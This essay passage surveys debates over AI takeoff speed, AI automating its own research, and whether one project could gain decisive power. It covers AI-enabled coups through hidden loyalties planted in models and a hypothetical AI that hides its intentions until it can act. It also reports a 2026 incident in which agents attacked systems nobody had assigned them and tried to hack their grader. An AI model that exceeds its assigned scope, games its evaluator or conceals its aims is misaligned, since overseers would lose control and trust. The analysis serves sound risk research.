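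In the discussion that followed, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people put in, and much less on how long they have, so it made sense to save resources until the problem took shape. Dai answered that this works badly for talent. Keeping a researcher out of the field today does not produce more researchers later, and a funder who saves money may later find plenty of it available but too few people to hire. The argument turned mainly to timing when Dai cited Paul Christiano, who thought foom fairly unlikely but gave about a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within twenty. Hanson called those "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them.

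Hanson restated the case in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but that people should usually wait until a problem appears in a substantial form, because they will know more by then. He accepted that foom (very fast self-improvement) would be a good reason to act early if it were likely, since the only chance to influence it would come beforehand.

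Whether to wait therefore depended on how much progress comes in a few large pieces, which Hanson calls lumpiness. Suppose that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it needs one great discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it next year, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify doing something. If it needs many small advances, next year is almost certainly too early. Hanson thought the evidence favoured small advances. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and records such as top locomotive speed rise fairly smoothly. He counted AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that had recently impressed many people, as a lump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

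Hanson also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away. To him, building a field of AI safety in 2019 was like building a field to study nuclear war in the year 1000. But by his own rule, people should start building a field about as long before it is needed as it takes to build. His advice to wait therefore depended on AI being distant as well as progressing smoothly. If human-level AI were twenty years away, smooth progress would be no reason to delay.

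### Why many researchers came to expect a slow takeoff

Many safety researchers came to expect gradual progress without accepting Hanson's dates. The 2020 survey described earlier found most of them less convinced of a fast takeover than when they entered the field. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) changed many minds.

Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, because the worse version is easier to build. It would have almost as much effect on growth and military power as AGI, so extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world that very powerful AI had already transformed. By the same reasoning, he expected AI that improves itself more slowly to come before AI that does so very quickly, and AI research to speed up in stages.

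Christiano thought the best counterexample to gradual progress was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Their brains are similar, but only humans build spacecraft. If an almost-human AI were as useless for research as a chimpanzee, the last small improvement could have enormous effects. But he argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies will try to make every version of their product as useful as they can.

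For Christiano, this made plans for a world much like 2018, in which one project is about to take over, less relevant than before, and plans for a world already in upheaval more relevant. One reader noted that a slow takeoff also makes it more important how much performance a system gives up to be safe. The first aligned system in a fast takeoff only has to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, but in a slow takeoff it may have to compete with dangerous systems already in use.

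Christiano still saw danger in a slow takeoff. People would have time to experiment with approaches to safety, and policymakers could come to understand AI and respond, but all this would happen within a few years, and people could easily fail if they had not prepared. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Some readers took away a more comforting message. One admitted that the phrase "slow takeoff" usually gave them a vague sense that existing institutions would cope.

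### How often technology has jumped

The research group AI Impacts looked for historical evidence in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The researchers extrapolated the past trend in some measure of technology, then calculated how many years of progress a single event had delivered at once. They called a jump large if it equaled more than a century of progress at the old rate, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. When Discover magazine covered the project early on, the researchers had listed two large jumps, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and were offering $50 to $500 for more examples.

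By April 2020, the research reported in Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) had examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons remained the most dramatic. Per unit of weight, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

Some of the other jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved for years after 1903 without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted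 that jump.

About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because people had suggested many of the trends for looking jumpy. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found large, robust jumps in about four of 50 technologies, or 8%, and said even that might be too high. Grace nevertheless concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Grace's study found no substantial jump in either of the two measures of AI progress it covered. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

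Grace did not use these results to rank areas of safety work. The results support treating a jump as unlikely but are far from ruling one out. They are also a reason to watch for changes in the rate of progress, since 15 of the 38 trends had at some point sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. Yet one reader who returned to the study two years later was surprised to have remembered it as showing that jumps "barely happen at all".

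In a long exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that technology can advance gradually without having gradual effects (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that some earlier system always resembles the decisive one. For instance, the physicists who built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had an almost self-sustaining one an hour earlier. But a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. An AI that could hide 95% of its intentions from its operators would have good reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide all of them might act on them. The behaviour would change suddenly even though the ability to hide intentions had grown smoothly.

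Yudkowsky also doubted that warnings would produce a sensible response. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, and governments still failed to take many of the steps he considered obvious, such as building more vaccine factories. He expected the world economy to stay roughly on trend until AI abruptly ended it.

### Fast progress without a jump

The foom scenario combines three claims: that capability jumps far above its trend, that this happens inside one project which leaves the others behind, and that AI drives the acceleration by doing AI research. The arguments for gradual progress are mostly about jumps. Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research, and disputed only that the effect would arrive all at once. (Whether one project can pull away from its rivals depends largely on the state of competition, and needs different evidence.)

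A simple model shows how self-improvement could be very fast without a jump. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers, and that the speed of this research is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Better software then speeds up the search for further improvements, but those improvements also get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next ones take:

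| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which people call a software-driven intelligence explosion. With r below 1, AI still does all the research, but each doubling takes longer. None of the three curves contains a jump. Research also requires experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow the process well before software reached its own limits.

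In 2023, Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model that includes investment, hardware and the gradual automation of jobs. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work to when it could do all of it. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that this would take less than a year, 50% that it would take less than three and 80% that it would take less than ten. These times are short partly because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

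Smooth progress might bring powerful AI sooner than a sudden breakthrough would. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that if AI improves smoothly, people can use each generation to help build the next. A sudden breakthrough would be more likely if AI had contributed little to AI research until shortly before powerful AI arrived.

### Has capability jumped?

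So far, AI capability has accelerated without making a large jump. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The length of the tasks that models can complete began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more training by trial and error. Human researchers developed those methods, so faster growth in the index is not by itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

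The event most like a jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's own estimates on the same index. Mythos scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic calculated that progress became 4.3 times as fast if the new trend starts with Opus 4.6, but only 1.9 times as fast if it starts one model earlier, with Opus 4.5. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the starting model, it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

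Even on the higher estimate, Mythos was less than a year ahead of schedule. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities. That standard is hard for a fast-moving technology to meet, since a decade of AI progress at recent rates is enormous. Still, Mythos was a far smaller jump than the arrival of nuclear weapons.

The gain also looks smaller when Mythos is compared with another company's model. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154 in November 2025 (margin of error roughly 152 to 158). Mythos scored about 161 nearly five months later, a gain of 7 points, while the earlier trend of about 15.5 points a year would have produced 6. The comparison is rough, because Epoch calculated one score and Anthropic the other. The sudden jump in the foom scenario has not happened, but it still could, because smooth progress so far would look much the same whether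 or not a threshold lay ahead.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now does a large share of the work at some leading companies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It also reported that Claude had run a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours. But humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

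In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The rise over six months is striking even if the exact percentage is unreliable.

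Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research, though. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because checking Claude's work takes time.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to infer the speed-up from the eightfold increase in code (Kwa, 2026). Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa found that every standard economic model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced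 about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thought this was somewhat too high as well.

Making researchers four times as productive does not make AI progress four times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments and share limited computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and estimates that about fivefold would be enough. It says that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of about eightfold.

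A simple formula shows how much this disagreement matters. It assumes that, with computing power held constant, progress is proportional to researcher productivity raised to a fixed exponent. Each estimate of the productivity gain needed to double progress then determines the exponent, and therefore how much a smaller gain would speed up progress.

| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Effect of a fourfold gain | Effect of a twofold gain |
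|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| AI Futures Project | 8× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic | 40× | 1.3× | 1.1× |

On all three estimates, AI had sped up progress but had not doubled its speed, even if the staff were right about the fourfold gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report also found that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was twice as fast.

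A month later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His language is stronger than the earlier statement's, but the two are compatible if a speed-up of, say, 60% counts as drastic.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking any of this. METR examined the question with a high level of access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

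According to Amodei, recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry, though the figures above cover only Anthropic. Anthropic also describes ways the trend could stall. Humans still do most of the work of deciding which problems matter and which results to trust, and models might never learn to do this well, even with more computing power and data. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow progress.

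Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving, including research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. A judge model that knew how each session had turned out preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's step in 51% of cases for the best model from November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

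AI has probably begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic, though by less than a factor of two. Nobody has shown that each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, as an intelligence explosion would require. But self-improvement can shorten the time available for safety work even without an explosion.

### What gradual progress did and did not provide

Gradual progress gave researchers time to experiment. Amodei thinks that slowing AI down to study its dangers would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. It would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he considered models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. Hanson had predicted something like this when he said that useful work on future problems usually needs concrete designs. A true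 foom would have given researchers no such period between harmless systems and overwhelming ones.

There were also visible warnings. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei reports that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Christiano's view predicts small failures like these, which would not have come before a sudden takeover.

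Yudkowsky's doubts about how people would respond have held up less well than he might have expected, but they are not refuted. Amodei cited the OpenAI incident as one of two reasons for proposing a slower pace, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. Yet METR's first readers could not see most of the important evidence about how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. People outside the companies can see that something has gone wrong without being able to tell how long they have to fix it.

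The belief that gradual progress would leave plenty of time has held up worst. According to Anthropic, the longest software tasks its models could complete grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to about 12 hours two years later. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That forecast may prove too alarming, but Hanson's estimate of at least a century to human-level AI now looks far too long. His advice to wait depended more on that estimate than on progress being gradual.

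Christiano's warning that a slow takeoff would last only a few years has held up much better, but the economic sign he used to define a slow takeoff has not appeared. World output would have to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, and by late 2026 it was growing far more slowly. AI was already doing a substantial part of the research at a leading company before it had much visible effect on world growth, which is the order Davidson expected. Anyone who had put off safety work until the economy took off would not have started it by then.

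## One project far ahead of the rest: the danger set aside because competition looked close

The foom scenario also assumed that one project would leave all the others behind. Some people who stopped expecting a sudden jump dropped that assumption too. Kokotajlo (2019) summarised their reasoning, as he had heard it, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. They argued that large jumps are rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They therefore expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread across many countries and firms that trade with one another and steal each other's technology. The front-runner's rivals would always be only slightly weaker and could unite against it, so nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

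Kokotajlo's summary doesn't cover what people should work on instead. A small group might gain enormous power without outpacing every rival, so the forecast alone doesn't justify postponing work on restraining a dominant project in favor of preparing for a world with many comparable projects.

### What a lead is worth

For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to dominate the world, whether or not it chose to.

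He began with military history, arguing that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He estimated that Germany in 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. In reality, several great powers advanced together and kept each other in check, so no country was ever 30 years ahead of the rest.

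When progress is faster, a shorter lead should be enough:

lead in ordinary years = lead in calendar years × speed of progress

At ten times the ordinary speed, a project 3 years ahead has the equivalent of a 30-year lead. At a hundred times, it needs to be only 0.3 years ahead, or less than four months.

Kokotajlo argued that secrecy could let a project get that far ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world. If each project can publish its discoveries or keep them to itself, and everyone can use whatever is public, then the leader is the project with more secret discoveries than any other single project, even if its rivals together discover far more.

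Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common, since the same kinds of people would be working in the same kinds of companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States. He also thought one AI project would leak far less than a whole economy, such as Britain's when it tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. A project wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors and parent companies were already covering large losses. DeepMind, for example, was losing about a billion dollars a year. Rivals might pool their research against the leader, but he expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, and a coalition that succeeded would in effect be another dominant project.

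In the scenario he thought plausible, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. One of them is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated that with 15 to 150 ordinary years, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50. Six months would equal 30 ordinary years only if progress were 60 times as fast as usual, so this scenario requires a speed in the upper part of Christiano's range.

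### The flaw in the argument

A few months later, Kokotajlo decided that the argument was wrong. He had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas that only the leader has and the time a rival needs to catch up. When everyone innovates faster, a rival needs less time to catch up on the same number of secret ideas.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that public research yields 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 more that it has kept secret. A rival that relies on public research needs three years to have as many ideas as the leader has now. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and reaches that number in less than four months. The lead still equals three years of public research at the old pace, but Kokotajlo needed it to equal thirty. The leader also keeps adding secrets, but if it makes only a tenth of its new ideas in-house, it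 adds about 110 a year. After two years at the faster pace, it has 520 secret ideas, equal to about five years of public research at the old pace.

The original multiplication works if nobody shares anything. Kokotajlo compared this case to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the more of their speed comes from the wind, the faster the time gap shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

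He still thought a dominant project was plausible, though he had once thought otherwise. He believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if somebody could keep it, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. He thought it would probably also be enough for a single company to be doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He agreed with a reader that leaks and spying depend on social habits that may not speed up along with the technology. If they don't, a decisive lead would be more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the shrinking of leads.

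The exchange also changed what Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones, and that a company (perhaps one already controlled by its own AI systems) might take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than war. It would need an advantage over the people and institutions that could stop it, which is much less than a thirty-year lead over the world.

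### Seizing power from inside a country

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, revived the concern in this form. Its main argument is that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do this work, a small group could seize and keep a country without persuading anyone.

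In one scenario, this happens openly. A head of state pushes for military AI systems that obey him, pointing out that he is the commander-in-chief. Developers train the systems to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority. In a crisis, the military deploys them quickly to keep up with a rival power. The systems then follow an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

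The chief executive of an AI company could also act in secret, by replacing its researchers with AI systems that obey only the executive and telling those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, including the ones the company sells to the army. The army would test what it buys, but the sabotage might have happened years earlier, and the only people with the expertise to find it might work for the company.

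A small group might also have exclusive access to the strongest AI. It could use that AI to design weapons, plan its political strategy or hack into someone else's military robots. Controlling part of the armed forces might be enough to seize power, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening.

Forethought expects such large differences in access for a reason similar to Kokotajlo's. Davidson gave a 40% chance that in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company that started four months behind could then be about three years behind, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Forethought adds that the leader could use its advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training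 runs.

Executives and officials could misuse their positions even if several companies were equally advanced. The danger is much greater if only one project remains, because nobody outside it would know enough to audit its models, and the government and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought lists reasons why the number of developers might grow, including the theft of models, higher profits and how easily DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caught up using relatively little computing power. It thinks these are weaker than the pressures towards fewer projects, such as rising costs and government plans to centralise AI.

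The argument assumes much more capable AI than existed in 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy. The open and secret routes also require armies and governments to use AI widely. The argument doesn't require that people have solved alignment. If the systems only pretend to be loyal, a coup might succeed at first and then leave the AI in control.

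The proposed safeguards mostly prevent anyone from having sole control. Companies would give many staff members and outside bodies access to their strongest systems, and independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought accepts there is a real risk that a leader who wants power will remove the safeguards first, but points out that a company cannot cancel government oversight on its own. Competition also helps, because a government can buy from several suppliers only if several exist.

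### Should the West have one AGI project?

The number of leading projects depends partly on policy. By the end of 2024, a US congressional commission had called for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, considered whether merging Western AGI development would be a good idea.

The main argument for merging AI projects into one is that companies would no longer neglect safety to race each other. Hadshar and Davidson thought this benefit could be modest, because regulation can also slow a race and companies sometimes compete to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all Western computing power could give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise its own development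 in response, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more determined attempts.

The clearest effect of merging would be on power, because a merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial reason to share its best systems, and it would work very closely with the government. Forethought therefore tentatively concluded that merging would probably do more harm than good. It was more confident that nobody should be very sure of the opposite. One reader replied that every extra project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned AI, which favours having fewer. Another thought the analysis had overlooked the most important effect of merging, which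 would be to slow AI progress a great deal.

Hadshar and Davidson also rejected the claim that a single project is inevitable. High costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support a second one. A government could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell competitors the models it trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. If the government created a single project, it could confine the project to basic training and safety tests while private companies adapted and sold the models. These limits would be easier to abandon than competition, because the project's survival would not depend on keeping them. Later discussion also covered projects run by several countries, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours such a project.

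Researchers can also plan for both outcomes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorts about 400 questions by four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and rates the risks of each response.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
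| The US government races to develop AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The institute strongly prefers the first scenario and considers a US national project unacceptably dangerous, but the agenda still includes questions about how such a project might measure its lead, avoid an authoritarian power grab or recognise that it should stop. The institute also doubts that the third scenario, the one closest to the world of 2025, can last, because it expects governments to get more involved as AI becomes militarily important. If it is right, the number of companies today is a poor guide to how many projects there will be when AI is powerful enough for a coup.

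The ratings are the institute's judgements, and other people would rate the risks differently. But they show why the number of projects can't be judged good or bad on its own. In the table, a national project has a lower risk of misuse than lightly regulated companies, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, but a higher risk of a lasting bad regime.

### How close the competition was in late 2026

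The leading companies were very close. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. A month earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had reported that older models from the same two companies shared first place and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February.

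Which company is ahead also depends on the task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's model a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 other tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. They ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering. That weakness matters here because a company that wants to automate its own research needs good software engineering more than record scores in mathematics.

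Forecasts of which developers would fall behind have not been very accurate. In the spring, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) said that the race between OpenAI and Anthropic was too close to call and that Google could not keep pace with them. By October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was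 177 days behind.

Other tests give different gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, including one for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also examines cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| What the test covers | Gap behind the best closed models | Source |
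|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

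The smallest gap appears in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), which noted that on one index in October the model scored above the best from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The larger gaps on secret questions suggest that some developers tune their models to well-known tests. Second Thoughts likewise found that Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use, and put the true gap at about eight months. It added that Chinese developers appear to rely heavily on American models, for instance to generate training data, so their progress might slow if the leaders slowed down. This help is the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy, and it is available only while the leaders let others use their models.

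For a coup by hacking, a gap in cybersecurity abilities would matter most. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be restricted to well-meaning actors. One test in Epoch AI's collection supports this. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Wide access makes a monopoly on hacking less likely, though it also gives criminals better tools. A six-month lead could still leave one group with attacks that nobody else can detect.

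All these figures compare public models. Companies use their models internally first, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier. Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 and released it in June. In the spring of 2026, only Anthropic's engineers could use Claude Mythos without restriction, while outsiders could use it just for cybersecurity work. If a company holds a model back for three months, a competitor three months behind its public models is six months behind its best one. These delays partly cancel out among the leading companies, which all have unreleased models, but not for courts, legislatures and auditors, which have none.

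### Three months at ten times the speed

Multiplying a lead by the speed of progress, as Kokotajlo does, gives an idea of how large such gaps could become. A three-month lead equals 2.5 years of ordinary progress if progress is ten times as fast as usual, and 25 years if it is a hundred times as fast. For that lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 120 times as fast as usual. The six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity would equal 30 years at about 55 times the usual speed. In 2026, AI was still speeding up research at Anthropic by less than a factor of two, so a three-month lead equaled less than six months of ordinary progress.

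The calculation uses the three-month gap between the best closed models and the best one that anyone can download. The lead of one top company over the next was close to zero, and multiplying that by any speed still gives close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the gap stays the same in calendar time. It would shrink if competitors could use the same faster research, as Kokotajlo realised. Even if competition was close before automation, the gap would grow if only the leader's research sped up, as in Forethought's example of a four-month gap that becomes about three years.

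Kokotajlo's thirty-year threshold is also hard to apply to AI software. The navy of 1880 could have sunk the navy of 1850 because somebody had built the ships. An AI company that made 30 years of software progress in a few months would still have to turn it into weapons, money or political influence, and factories take time to build even for a superintelligent planner. Hacking requires much less of this extra work, which is another reason the gap in cybersecurity deserves more attention than the gap in general ability.

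### Close competition and concentrated power

The forecast of close competition was right for the period up to late 2026. Several companies were near the front and the top places changed often, even though, as Kokotajlo expected, the leading companies published few of their methods and kept some of their best models to themselves. His estimate of 30% or more concerned a period of much faster progress that has not yet arrived. The people he was answering also made a claim about that period, so neither claim can be tested yet.

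The forecast of close competition did not justify neglecting concentrated power. Forethought argues that a coup requires an advantage over a country's own institutions, which two equally advanced companies could each have. Rivalry can even contribute to the danger, since armies that fear falling behind have a reason to deploy AI before anyone has settled whose orders it will follow. A government could also end the competition by merging the projects, however close they had been.

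It is hard to say how much work the forecast discouraged. Forethought still described the implications of such advanced AI as understudied in April 2025, more than five years after Kokotajlo's essay, but researchers may have overlooked coups for many other reasons. There was also little reason to defer the work, because much of it is useful however many projects there are. Forethought gave two examples in 2024: ways to stop anyone from building secret loyalties into AI systems, and better protection against model theft.

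## Compute overhang: the danger used to argue against pausing

People set aside the dangers of fast self-improvement and a runaway leader because the scenarios behind them looked unlikely, but they used compute overhang as a reason not to slow AI down. They argued that if governments stopped companies from training larger models while chipmakers kept making better chips, computing power would accumulate and AI capability would jump as soon as the ban ended. A pause intended to give safety researchers more time could then leave them with less at the most dangerous stage.

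### Two meanings of one phrase

Bostrom's version of the danger, which does not involve a pause, arises when the hardware for a very capable AI exists before the software. The AI's owners, or the AI itself, can then use the spare hardware to improve the system or to copy it onto thousands of machines at once, which could turn one system into a large workforce within days.

This kind of overhang is hard to avoid with current ways of building AI, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics chips (GPUs) but could probably run it on eight, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a model three times as large needs nine times as much computing power to train but only three times as much to run. If its training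 took equally long, it would need 90,000 chips, which could then run 3,750 copies.

The policy version starts with a rule that limits training. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman defines an overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission. A company could use its chips to serve customers until the rule ended, then switch them to training.

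### OpenAI's argument for short timelines

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then have a slow takeoff. He thought a short timeline would make coordination easier and would probably slow takeoff, because a smaller compute overhang would build up beforehand. A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt and to solve the safety problem by experiment.

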